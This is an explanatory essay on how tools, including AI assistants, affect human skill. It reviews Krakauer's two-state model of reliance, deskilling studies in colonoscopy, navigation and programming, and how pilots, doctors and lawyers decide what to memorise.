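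By this argument, she has much less reason to memorise the exact kidney result at which she must reduce a dose, or the dose of a drug that she prescribes every other year. If she knows that weak kidneys affect the dose, she will know to look for the number and will understand it when she finds it. She can then decide whether it is worth memorising, as she would for any single fact. An isolated fact can usually stay in the file if she doesn't need it to understand other facts or to notice a problem.

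Even if the hospital's software warns her about furosemide, she must understand the warning well enough to decide what to prescribe instead.

She also has to practise using what she learns. The question "What kind of drug is furosemide?" on a flashcard shows her which fact to recall, but when she reads a patient's chart she has to work that out herself. If she wants the danger to come to mind on the ward, she should also practise finding mistakes in charts without being told where they are.

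## Whether skill survives when a tool does the work

If the hospital's software checks every chart for dangerous drug combinations, the doctor will get little practice at finding them herself. A doctor who could already do it may lose the skill, and one who started work after the software arrived may never acquire it. Nobody would notice on an ordinary day, because both would prescribe safely with the software running. But they would lack unaided competence, the ability to perform well without the tool.

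In *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, Krakauer (2026) proposes a mathematical model of when skill survives the use of a tool. He calls a tool complementary if people keep what they learned with it after it is gone, as he thinks they do with a map. He calls a tool competitive if it leaves people less able to do the task without it, and his main example is satellite navigation.

### A model with two stable states

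The model follows two quantities, each between 0 and 1. Competence, *c*, is how well a person does the task without the tool. Reliance, *x*, is the share of the steps that she hands over to it. With *c* in place of Krakauer's Greek iota, they change over time like this:

> Rate of change of competence = *r*(1 − *x*)(*τ* − *c*) − *μxc*
>
> Rate of change of reliance = *βaS*(1 − *x*) − (*α*(1 − *a*) + *ε*)*x*

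In the first equation, competence grows through the steps she does herself, 1 − *x*, and grows faster the further she is below her ceiling, *τ*. It shrinks through the steps she hands over, and shrinks faster the more competence she has. Krakauer sets the speed of learning, *r*, at 1 and the speed of loss, *μ*, at 1.2.

In the second equation, *a* is the availability of the tool, from 0 to 1, and *S* is the temptation to use it. *S* equals 1/(1 + e^(12(*c* − 0.5))), so it stays near 0 while competence is well above 0.5 and rises steeply towards 1 as competence falls past 0.5. Reliance therefore grows when the tool is available and the person is bad at the task. The last part of the equation describes people giving up the tool, which they do faster when it is less available. Krakauer sets *β* at 3, *α* at 1 and *ε* at 0.1.

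In these equations, a doctor who hands over more steps gets worse at them, which gives her more reason to hand them over. At an availability of 0.6, her competence can settle at 0.99, where she hands over about 1% of the steps, or at 0.19, where she hands over about 78%. A third balance point, at 0.67, is unstable, so a small change in competence in either direction sends her to one of the other two.

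Both states are possible only when availability is between about 0.38 and 0.87. Below 0.38 everybody ends up competent, and above 0.87 everybody ends up dependent. Within that range, the outcome depends on the person's history. Someone who meets the tool before learning the task becomes dependent once availability passes 0.38, while a well-trained person stays competent up to 0.87. If availability then rises to 0.9, her skill also collapses, to less than 0.1. Lowering availability to 0.6 won't restore it, because she is now on the wrong side of the balance point, and availability has to fall below 0.38 before she recovers.

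Krakauer uses this to explain why adults who learned arithmetic before they had calculators can still do sums by hand decades later. He predicts that a child who gets a calculator first will stay dependent on it, and concludes that schools should teach arithmetic before calculators and programming before coding assistants.

### Tools that a user can rebuild in the mind

The ceiling *τ* is the tool's transparency, the share of its working that a user can rebuild in her mind. Expert abacus users, for instance, can calculate on an imagined abacus. Satellite navigation gives instructions but hides the calculation behind them, and Krakauer estimates its transparency at 0.25, compared with 0.93 for a map. In the model, when transparency is below 0.5, practice can't raise a person's skill above the level at which the temptation to rely on the tool takes over, so she becomes dependent however skilled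 she was at the start.

He gives AI language models two places in this scheme. A user who reconstructs and checks an answer has to learn only the method behind it, which he sets at 200 units against a learning budget of 1,000. To replace the model, a user who just accepts answers would have to learn all of it, which he sets at 500 million units, so the ceiling shrinks in proportion, to practically nothing.

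Krakauer also considers people who aren't sure what they are trying to achieve. He argues that if the tool is better than they are at working out the goal, it ends up choosing the goal and they carry it out. They can't reverse this, because the tool's way of choosing is too large for them to learn. His proof assumes that whichever party would reach the goal fastest gets to set it, but a hospital can require a doctor to decide what a treatment is for, even when software would decide sooner.

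### How much of the model is measured

Krakauer chose the values that produce the thresholds of 0.38 and 0.87 rather than estimating them from data. If he makes skills hard to acquire and maintain, both thresholds fall, and beyond a certain difficulty the two states merge into one that declines gradually. Nobody has measured availability on his scale either. He describes AI that is everywhere and effortless to use as a case with two stable states, but with his numbers an availability above 0.87 leaves only the dependent one. A calculator on every phone must be close to that level, yet adults who learned arithmetic before they had one seem to have kept the skill.

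Krakauer's conclusion about opaque tools depends on a questionable assumption. When he runs the model with such a tool, he lowers the user's starting competence to the tool's ceiling, on the grounds that "a user cannot start above what the tool exposes". But a taxi driver who learned the city from maps still knows it after she buys a satellite navigator. The first equation also treats all practice as practice with the tool, so even the steps that an expert does herself would lower her competence towards the tool's ceiling. Krakauer does say that he is describing only people who always work with tools, but people can learn from more than one. The doctor can use an opaque AI assistant at work and study from a textbook at home.

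He grades the evidence for two stable states as "moderate; indirect". The evidence is mainly accounts of pilots who seldom fly by hand, lose confidence, and so prefer the autopilot even more. A direct test would make a tool more available to some people until they lost the skill, then make it less available and see whether they stayed bad at the task at levels of availability where they had once been good. If people only got rusty and recovered with practice, that would support the first equation but not the two states. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) presents a different model that also has tipping points, and describes irreversible decline caused by AI as a modelling hypothesis and an open empirical question.

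### Skills that people already had

People lose skills they stop using. Krakauer draws on a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, which combined 189 results from 53 studies. The loss was close to zero immediately after training and reached about 1.4 standard deviations, a very large loss, after a year without practice. Mental skills that depend on accuracy faded faster than physical skills that depend on speed. Krakauer fitted these figures and estimated that half of the eventual loss had happened after about 48 days for mental skills and 106 days for physical ones. These figures are for complete disuse, but most people who work with a tool still do part of the task.

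Airline pilots are a better test, since they learned to fly by hand and then spent years with an autopilot. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' manual flying skills were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of where the aircraft was without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

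Hand-flying skill can still decline without practice, however. Haslbeck and Hoermann found in 2016 that pilots' hand-flying performance depended much more on how recently they had practised than on their total experience or the time since their training. This is good evidence for the first equation, but a problem for the claim that prior learning protects a skill. Krakauer uses automation-dependent pilots as his example of an untrained user whose performance collapses at low availability, yet airline pilots are among the most thoroughly trained tool users.

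The most discussed evidence about AI comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies, in which they use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. From then on, the software was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

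The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true fall could be small or large.

Patients in the later period were a little younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it. The fall in detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that doctors may have looked less carefully because they were busier. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI.

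Critics whom Margondai and colleagues cite add that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, and that its other measures didn't fall significantly. One of those measures, the average number of adenomas found per patient, supports the critics less than they suggest. It fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main result, but the study was too small to rule out chance. Advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, support the critics better, because the doctors found as many as before.

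Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without the software after it arrived, and three months of partial use is a short time to forget what they had practised for an average of 27.6 years. They may simply have become less watchful. Scientific American reports a similar explanation from the researchers, that continuous exposure to AI can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused". The effect on patients would be the same, but a doctor can recover her attention faster than a lost skill.

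The researchers had expected experience to protect the doctors. The Hospitalist reports that they were surprised that detection rates fell further in centres where they had started higher. Some of that may be chance, since a centre that has done unusually well for three months will tend to do worse in the next three. The evidence from other hospitals is mixed. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that a prospective trial found that AI made doctors neither better nor worse at working without it.

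### Skills that people never acquired

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes using existing skills from forming new ones, and notes that the data now collected on AI at work mostly cover the use of existing skills. Controlled experiments have tested skill formation more directly. According to the paper's summary, they find that AI improves performance while people are using it, but leaves their later unaided performance unchanged or worse, depending on how they use it.

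With satellite navigation, it is easy to confuse failing to learn a route with losing the ability to learn routes. In a 2008 comparison that Krakauer cites, people who followed a satellite device on foot learned less about their route than people who used a map or had walked it before, but this is evidence only of the first. The main evidence for the second is a 2020 study by Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot. Among 50 drivers, those who had used satellite navigation more had worse spatial memory. When the researchers retested some of them three years later, the heavier users had declined more. These users hadn't started out with a poorer sense of direction, which makes it less likely that bad navigators had simply bought more devices. But only 13 people took the second test, so Krakauer's grade of "strong" for this evidence is too generous.

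The device's design also matters. In *Get the unbalance right*, Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026) mention navigation systems that help users form a mental map and seem to improve their navigation without harming spatial memory. They consider most worries about long-term harm speculative so far.

For a randomised experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers with at least a year's experience of Python to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

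The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks, although the paper gives it as 17%. They didn't finish significantly faster on average, because some spent up to 11 of the 35 minutes allowed writing questions to the assistant. All of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The score gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. People with many years of programming experience also scored lower with AI than without it, so general experience didn't make up for missing practice with the new library.

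*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Students who practised with an ordinary AI chatbot solved 48% more during practice than students who had only their books and notes, but scored 17% lower in an exam without the chatbot. Others used a version that withheld the answers and gave hints prepared with teachers. They solved 127% more than the book group during practice, but did about as well in the exam. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) adds that students with the ordinary chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less.

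Maier and colleagues expected to find the same harm in adults practising fractions, but did not. People who had an AI assistant for ten practice problems later solved 62% of the test problems without it, compared with 65% for those who had practised alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a considerable loss or a modest gain. The assistant gave hints unless someone asked outright for the answer, and fewer than 40% of the people given the assistant with no further intervention ever asked. In Bastani's study, most conversations with the ordinary chatbot included a request for a solution.

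### Why calculators did so little harm

Research on calculators in schools suggests that tools that do the work don't generally prevent people from learning it. Two meta-analyses examined the effects of calculators, Hembree and Dessart (1986) with 79 studies and Ellington (2003) with 54. Margondai and colleagues summarise both as showing that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills.

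Ellington found clear improvement when students could use calculators in both lessons and tests. When students took the test without calculators, the results were mixed, though using them in lessons didn't hold students back. Hembree and Dessart found gains in pencil-and-paper skills in most school years, but sustained calculator use seemed to hinder average students in fourth grade, at about age nine. Children are still learning written arithmetic at roughly that age, so the exception fits Krakauer's advice about order.

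The overall result is harder to reconcile with Krakauer's account of transparency. A pocket calculator shows no more of its working than a satellite navigator does, so children can't learn long division by watching one. The children learned it anyway because their teachers taught the method alongside. Krakauer holds up the abacus as a transparent tool, but in a one-year trial, children who learned to calculate on an imagined abacus did no better than children who learned by other methods, which is a weaker result than his theory might suggest. A tool's transparency seems to matter less when someone is teaching the skill.

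Margondai and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This is reassuring about general decline, although cognitive impairment may also lead people to stop using their devices. The meta-analysis offers little evidence about whether a particular skill survives, and neither it nor the calculator studies involved a tool that could do all of a student's homework.

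### Learning the task before using the tool

The doctor might try to protect her skill by learning to check charts before she switches the software on. Krakauer predicts that two courses with identical content will have opposite lasting effects if one introduces the tool early and the other late. Nobody has run that experiment over years, but Florean and colleagues tested the effect of order within a single session.

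In one experiment, 137 students used maps to plan the shortest route through eight places, obeying two rules about the order of visits. Half practised with a pen, which let them mark places and rules on the map, and half planned in their heads. Everyone then did some maps with the pen and some without. Students who had practised with the pen took 67 to 75 seconds longer per map when they lost it, and planned worse routes. Students who had practised without it saved only about 30 seconds when they got it.

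Florean and colleagues conclude that it is harder to give up an easy method that uses the pen than to adopt one. Averaging their groups suggests a simpler reading:

| Seconds per map | Tested with the pen | Tested without the pen |
|---|---|---|
| Practised with the pen | 163 | 235 |
| Practised without the pen | 176 | 207 |

Each half of the students was faster than the other in the condition it had practised, which is enough to make losing the pen seem to matter more than gaining it. Still, when neither half had the pen, the students who had practised with it were about 28 seconds slower than the others. When both had it, those who had practised without it were only about 13 seconds slower. If the doctor can't be sure of having her software, it is safer for her to start without it. The difference between losing and gaining the pen disappeared among students with high working memory, and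 they all practised on only six maps, so the experiment can't show that anyone became stuck depending on the pen.

Prior skill also helps people understand what a tool produces. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. Some used a coding agent, an AI system that edits the user's code directly. Others used a chatbot that gave only short general examples, so they had to write the code themselves. Beginners with the agent produced code as accurate as that of more skilled students, but understood it less well.

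### Explaining and checking the answers

Krakauer's two places for AI models imply that people keep more skill if they work through the answers they get. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of how their AI users worked, and sorted them into six patterns:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
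| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and check errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% |

The groups are tiny. People also chose their own way of working, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn and might have scored well anyway. But the bottom row is still a useful warning. These people constantly had the assistant check their code, and they learned least because they didn't do the checking themselves.

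Researchers have found it hard to confirm that explanations play a larger role. *Patterns of Learner-AI Interaction and Academic Performance in an Object-Oriented Programming Course* (2026) describes a group of students who used AI a lot for explanations and finding errors but rarely to write code. They did no better than other students in assessments without AI. Reading an explanation can feel like learning even when it gives the student nothing to do.

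Reviewing finished work doesn't seem to replace doing it either. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, the agent summarised its work and showed students each change, which they could accept or reject. They still scored much lower than the chatbot users on questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Those who accepted changes automatically or pasted in the instructions tended to understand least. When everyone later had to extend their program without the agent, the agent users did slightly better, but only because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had written their own did better.

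People may check more actively if they know there is something to find. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students worked with AI code that contained deliberate mistakes, and said they practised reading, tracing and repairing programs. The study relied on their own reports, so it doesn't show that they got better at these tasks. Still, a chart with a planted error would at least require the doctor to do the part of the work that her software normally does.

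AI can also teach by example. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people practised writing cover letters with an AI tool that showed them good examples. They put in less effort during practice but later wrote better letters unaided than people who had searched the web or received personal feedback from human editors. So less effort doesn't always mean less learning, at least where a good example shows people most of what they need to know. In another experiment the paper describes, students who had to come up with ideas before consulting an AI gained nothing at the time but improved most on a later task without it.

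### Prompts and feedback

A tool could also show its users how much of the work they are handing over. Maier and colleagues tested this on 704 people, using their fraction problems. After each problem, some people saw a short message about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their understanding next time. The message included no instruction to ask for less help. Others earned ten points for a correct answer if they had worked alone or asked only for guidance, and one point if they had asked for the answer.

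The messages roughly halved the odds of asking for the answer to a problem. About as many people asked at least once, but those who did asked again on the next problem 56% of the time instead of 70%. People who got the messages also had about 1.5 times the odds of solving a test problem unaided. That result is significant only by a one-tailed test, which the researchers had specified in advance, and the 95% confidence interval, from 0.98 to 2.33, just includes 1, which would mean no effect. People who got the messages without the points solved 67% of the test problems, hardly more than the 65% for people who had never had the assistant. So the feedback may have prevented a loss, but there is no sign that it made AI better than practising alone.

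The points didn't significantly reduce requests for answers or improve test scores. They made people use the assistant less in general, including for help that might have taught them something.

Kewenig and colleagues asked 297 office and professional workers to write two briefs with AI. For the first brief, prompts required half of them to specify their goals and break the task into parts before the AI would produce a draft. This group wrote better briefs both times, even though they wrote the second without the prompts. They also seemed to remember the topics better three days later. But everyone still had the AI for the second brief, so the lasting benefit was in how well they worked with it, and the experiment didn't test whether they could write better alone.

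The people who got these prompts rated the AI as less helpful and more tiring, even though they did better work. Balepur and colleagues found a similar mismatch among their students, who preferred the agent because it was quick and easy but reported that they understood their code less well.

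## What professionals must know by heart

A hospital can't have its doctors practise everything they might have to do without software, so it has to choose what they practise. Other professions have faced the same choice, and some wrote down their reasons. Pilots and lawyers argue mostly about how quickly a person must act and what happens if she gets it wrong, and they rarely mention the philosophical case for allowing tools in exams.

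### Steps that pilots take before they read

Airline pilots read most of their emergency procedures from checklists but learn a few steps, called memory items, by heart. *Checklist memory items* (2013), a research report for the European aviation safety agency (EASA), quotes the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which defines a memory item as an action that a crew must take so quickly after something goes wrong that consulting a checklist isn't practical. In the time it takes to read one, the pilots might lose control or pass out, or the aircraft might suffer damage that makes continued safe flight unlikely. When an airliner loses cabin pressure, for example, the pilots put on their oxygen masks first, because at cruising height they may have less than a minute of clear thought left.

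A single emergency can call for both memory and reading. AOPA's *Training tip when the checklist can wait*, written for private pilots, gives the example of an engine that stops at cruising height. The pilot must immediately adjust the angle at which the wing meets the air, so that the aircraft doesn't stall (lose the lift that holds it up), and then glide towards an airport or the best landing place she can find. After that she may have time to read the checklist for restarting the engine. Under the FAA's test standards, when reading a checklist would be impractical or unsafe, the examiner assesses the memory items and then whether the pilot goes back to the checklist once she can.

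Pilots disagree about which steps they should memorise. Air Facts Journal's *Checklist vs. memory items* (2021) objects to treating a generator failure like an impending stall. A pilot close to a stall must react by instinct, but after a generator failure she usually has some battery power and time to read a checklist. The article also describes a change in the FAA's attitude to stalls. Instructors used to stress losing as little height as possible, but the newer advice is to escape the stall at once, even if that means losing height. A memorised reaction is harder to update than a printed checklist, which an airline can quickly reprint, because every pilot who learned the old reaction has to unlearn it.

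Some airlines have cut down their memory items or moved the first steps onto a card within the pilots' reach, because people recall steps badly under stress and a fast action can be the wrong one. In January 1989 an engine failed on a British Midland Boeing 737. The crew shut down the other engine, which was working, and 47 people died when the aircraft crashed near the English village of Kegworth.

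Au (2005), in *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items*, gave pilots a surprise test on memory items, the emergency steps they must know by heart. Airlines normally test these at scheduled checks, and Au suspected that pilots prepare for the checks and do worse months later. Sixteen Boeing 737 pilots at a major American airline took the test at a table, using five emergency checklists. They made mistakes in identifying what had failed, choosing the checklist and carrying out the steps.

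Au's study had no group that read the steps from a card, so it can't show how many of these mistakes a card would have prevented. A card could hardly have prevented the first kind, because a pilot who misidentifies the failure will reach for the wrong card. The NASA researcher Burian, whose study included interviews with more than 50 crew members involved in emergencies and other incidents, concludes that no checklist is perfect, because a single one is unlikely to fit every situation in which a crew might need it. Whether pilots memorise the steps or read them, they need to understand the aircraft well enough to recognise what is wrong with it.

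The FAA's definition gives a clear reason for memorising a step, but airlines still have to judge which steps meet it, and they have not all chosen the same ones.

### Speeds that no pilot has to memorise

Pilots leave some information on paper that is just as dangerous to get wrong. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins describes how crews of the McDonnell Douglas MD-80 keep track of their speeds before landing. He is a cognitive scientist and a pilot, and had watched more than 100 airline flights from the cockpit.

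An airliner's wing is shaped for fast flight. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew extends panels called slats and flaps, which give the wing more lift. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, and the speeds depend on the aircraft's weight. At 122,000 pounds, the crew must extend the slats before slowing below 227 knots and the flaps before slowing below 177. With the flaps fully extended, the landing speed is 128 knots. Getting this wrong can cause a fatal crash, yet nobody expects the pilots to know the numbers. They follow a routine:

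1. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when there is little else to do, the pilot who isn't flying reads the aircraft's weight from a gauge. She opens a booklet at the card for that weight and puts it where both pilots can see it.
2. She reads the speeds aloud, and each pilot slides small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the rim of their own airspeed dial.
3. Nearer the runway, each pilot compares the markers with the card and with the other pilot's dial.
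4. As the aircraft slows and the needle approaches a marker, the crew changes the flaps or slats.

Hutchins argues that the cockpit as a whole, including the pilots, the card and the dials, remembers the speeds. He denies that the markers help the pilots remember them. Once the markers are in place, the pilots no longer need the numbers, because they only have to see how close the needle is to a marker. A defender of embedded cognition could accept this account of what the pilots do and say that they have good external aids.

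The pilots still need some knowledge of their own. They have to remember which flap setting each marker stands for, because the dial doesn't show it. They must also hold a speed in mind while they slide the marker, and Hutchins thinks swapping two digits is probably the most common mistake. Experienced pilots can compare the speeds on the card with what they would expect at that weight. They also use the dial in a way its designers hadn't planned. One orange marker is about ten knots wide at its base, so if the needle points at any part of it, the aircraft is within five knots of its target.

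Hutchins never saw a crew fail to work out and set the speeds on any of his flights. But his account of the routine is stylised, and he doesn't measure how often a marker ends up in the wrong place. The later paper *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)* argues that his account doesn't fully describe how people and instruments work together in the cockpit.

Landing speeds are an exception to the idea that people should memorise whatever is dangerous to get wrong. Crews need them on every flight, and a mistake can kill everyone on board. But the speeds change with the aircraft's weight, and the crew knows half an hour ahead that it will need them. With that much notice, it is safer to write the numbers down and have two people check them than to rely on memory.

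### Doctors and their reference books

Doctors usually have at least a few minutes to look something up. Many use a point-of-care reference, a database such as UpToDate that summarises diagnosis and treatment for use while seeing patients, but they don't always consult it. In a 2014 review of earlier studies, Guilherme Del Fiol and colleagues found that clinicians raised about one question for every two patients. They tried to answer only half, although they found answers to nearly 80% of those they pursued. Lack of time was one of the main obstacles. Many of the studies predate fast phones, so doctors may look up more now. But researchers could count only the questions that doctors knew they had.

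Medical specialists in the United States have to show from time to time that their knowledge is current. The American Board of Internal Medicine used to give them a closed-book exam, but in 2018 it began letting them use UpToDate. Since 2022 they have also been able to answer questions online over five years, with four minutes for each. They may consult any reference but not another person. The time limit means they still need to know some facts by heart, because a doctor who looks up every fact in a complicated case will run out of time.

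Before the change, Rebecca Lipner and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 825 physicians, published in 2017. Everyone took the same version of the exam, with or without the UpToDate database and with normal or extra time. Those with the database spent an average of 110 seconds on each question, compared with 79 for those without it. The questions separated stronger doctors from weaker ones slightly better when the database was available, contrary to the board's main worry that weak doctors would score well by looking up answers. The exam still seemed to measure the same ability.

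This is good evidence that allowing books doesn't ruin an exam. It doesn't show which kind of exam better identifies doctors who treat patients well, because the researchers compared the exams with each other, not with the doctors' work. In 2016 Steven Durning and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of open- and closed-book exams, found too little evidence to justify using only one kind, and suggested combining them.

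The type of exam also affects how people study. Pooja Agarwal and Henry Roediger found in 2011 that students who expected an open-book test did worse on a later closed-book test than students who had expected a closed-book one. The result was similar for people who expected to keep their word lists.

The board still gives new specialists a closed-book exam, even though they use the same references at work as their older colleagues. One defence of the difference is that a doctor should prove once that she has the background to use a reference well. Custom probably explains some of it too, since nothing in the trial suggests that an open book would have hidden the weak candidates.

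### What a new lawyer should recall

American law graduates normally have to pass a bar exam before they can practise, and they have traditionally prepared by memorising a great many rules. In *Building a Better Bar*, Merritt and Cornett (2020) investigated what new lawyers actually need. They held 50 focus groups in 18 places, 41 with new lawyers and nine with supervisors.

Participants said that new lawyers should never rely on what they had memorised for the exam. One warned that a lawyer who works from memory will "get sued". Another, who has to cite a specific rule, saw no point in telling a client or a court "I think it's 21 days". Supervisors wanted new lawyers to be familiar with the law but saw no need for them to memorise it. Some participants came to rely more on memory as they gained experience, because they used the same rules repeatedly.

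Merritt and Cornett conclude that closed-book exams are a poor measure of minimum competence, the least that a lawyer must be able to do to represent clients safely. If states keep essay and multiple-choice questions, they recommend letting candidates use books. Their twelve requirements for competence include understanding the basic concepts in many subjects and being able to spot a legal issue and research it.

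The focus groups are good evidence of how careful lawyers think they should work. But these lawyers had already done the memorising, so the groups are weaker evidence that it was useless. Months of study may have helped them notice the issues they then looked up, and they would find it hard to judge how much it helped.

Some of the mistakes the new lawyers in the study described happened because nothing prompted them to look anything up. A company lawyer compromised the confidentiality of legal advice because she didn't notice that outsiders were in the meeting. Another lawyer told a mediator her client's bottom line without the client's permission. The new lawyers had memorised the rules of professional conduct for the exam but still struggled to recognise a problem in the middle of a conversation, so having a rule book at hand wouldn't have helped either.

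The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) has since replaced its exam in some states with the NextGen Uniform Bar Exam. It decided early on to keep the exam closed-book, while AccessLex (2021), a body that supports legal education, was still asking whether lawyers had to memorise rules at all. An NCBE committee then considered each topic in two steps. It first decided whether the exam should cover the topic, based on how often new lawyers meet it, how widely it comes up in specialised work, and how serious the consequences would be if a lawyer knew nothing about it. It then decided how much detail lawyers should recall without research, based on how complex the rule is, how quickly they must act, and whether the rule is stable and much the same in most states. For instance, a lawyer has only seconds to object to a question in court, but can usually check a filing deadline at her desk.

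NCBE's *What do the stars mean on the NextGen UBE content scope outline?* explains that a star marks the topics bar exam candidates must know from memory. For a topic without a star, the exam may supply the relevant statute or case. If it doesn't, candidates must recognise that the topic is at issue but don't have to recall the rule.

The unstarred topics fit the focus groups' experience well. A lawyer who recognises that a conversation raises a question of confidentiality can stop and look up the exact rule if she has forgotten it.

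The choice of which topics to star rests more on judgment than on experiment. NCBE had surveyed more than 14,000 lawyers about their work, and the committee had sensible criteria, but nobody has tested whether clients fare better when their lawyers know the starred topics by heart. The old exam had even less evidence behind it. Merritt and Cornett point out that the profession had lacked an agreed, evidence-based definition of minimum competence for more than a century. Experts had defended the exam by showing that its scores correlated with law school grades and law school admission test scores, but those correlations don't show that people who pass make safer lawyers.

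### The first NextGen results

Less emphasis on memorisation is one of the new exam's stated aims, according to Gayle and Acosta (2026). NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) counts 2,640 people who completed it in July 2026. Washington state had to cancel its sitting because of problems with the computers. Hill (2026), in *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund*, reports that 171 candidates there took a replacement exam on 3 September, and that the state offered others admission without an exam. That makes Washington's pass rate hard to interpret. These are the rates for the five other states that used NextGen, from NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026):

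| | All candidates, July 2025 (old exam) | All candidates, July 2026 (NextGen) | Repeat candidates, July 2025 | Repeat candidates, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 58% | 63% | 27% | 38% |
| Idaho | 81% | 80% | 54% | not listed |
| Maryland | 63% | 69% | 26% | 40% |
| Missouri | 79% | 77% | 34% | 34% |
| Oregon | 75% | 80% | 28% | 44% |

Pass rates rose in three of these states, while they fell in most of the places that gave the older uniform exam in 2026. Repeat candidates, who had failed a bar exam before, improved most, perhaps because a test with less memorising suited them better. But each state also had to choose a pass mark on a new scale, and all five chose one between 610 and 620, as NCBE (2025) had recommended. If those marks were slightly more lenient than the old ones, pass rates would have risen anyway. NCBE warns against comparing scores on the two exams.

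The results also can't show whether the committee starred the right topics. Candidates receive a single overall score (The Bar Examiner, 2026), so nobody outside NCBE can compare how they did on rules they had to recall and rules they were given.

*Bar Prep in the Big Easy* (Law School Academic Support Blog, 2026) describes a conference in New Orleans where teachers who had prepared candidates for NextGen compared notes. They reported that students with little practical experience had struggled more with the skills on the new exam, and that even reading comprehension had been difficult. These are impressions, some from staff of a company that sells preparation courses, but they agree with the baseball study, in which having the text in front of them did little to help readers who didn't know the game.

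### Details that programmers don't bother to remember

Programmers generally need no licence, so each decides what to learn. In *Two Studies of Opportunistic Programming* (2009), Joel Brandt and colleagues watched 20 programmers build an online chat room. The programmers spent 19% of their time on the web, in an average of 18 visits each, and used it for three purposes.

Some visits were for learning. A programmer who had never used a technique might spend tens of minutes on tutorials, trying out the examples. Other visits were for clarification, when she knew roughly what she wanted but not how to write it in this language, and these took about a minute. The shortest were reminders, when she knew the technique well but looked up a detail, such as the exact form of a command, because she didn't think it worth remembering. Brandt and colleagues also analysed a month of queries to a programming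 search site and saw signs of both learning and reminding.

A programmer loses little by relying on reminders because she recognises the right line when she sees it, and the computer will often reject a wrong one within seconds. A doctor who copies the wrong dose gets no such warning until it is too late. Programmers don't always get one either, since a program with a security hole may run perfectly well.

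AI assistants have made many of these visits unnecessary. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) estimated that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release. This probably does no harm when programmers only need reminders of details they had chosen not to learn. But in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, participants were learning a library that none of them had used before, which is Brandt's first situation, and those with AI learned less about it.

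A programmer in 2009 who copied an example from a tutorial still had to fit it into her own program, which taught her something about both the example and the program. If a coding agent also does that work, she has less reason to know the commands, but she still has to know what the program should do and how to check whether it does.

Many employers have nevertheless asked applicants to write code on a whiteboard, without references and with an interviewer watching. This custom seems outdated. In 2020 Mahnaz Behroozi and colleagues gave 48 students a problem to solve at a whiteboard, some in front of an observer and some alone. Being watched cut their performance by more than half, so such interviews may measure applicants' nerves more than their knowledge.

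### Open internet and a compulsory video

Danish schools went further than the medical board when they let students use the internet in their final exams. Heersmink and Knight, relying on a 2011 news report, describe a pilot scheme that Denmark later extended. Students had already been using material on CD-ROM. In exams on Danish, they might be asked to interpret speeches, documentaries and film clips together. In mathematics, they could look up a formula online and check their answers on a calculation website.

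Students still had to know which formula to look for and which historical figures mattered in a text. Heersmink and Knight report no comparison of what students learned under the old and new rules. The scheme also dates from a time when a website could supply a formula but the student usually had to choose the method. A student could now give an AI assistant the whole question without contacting anyone, so banning messages between students no longer ensures that they do the work the exam was meant to test.

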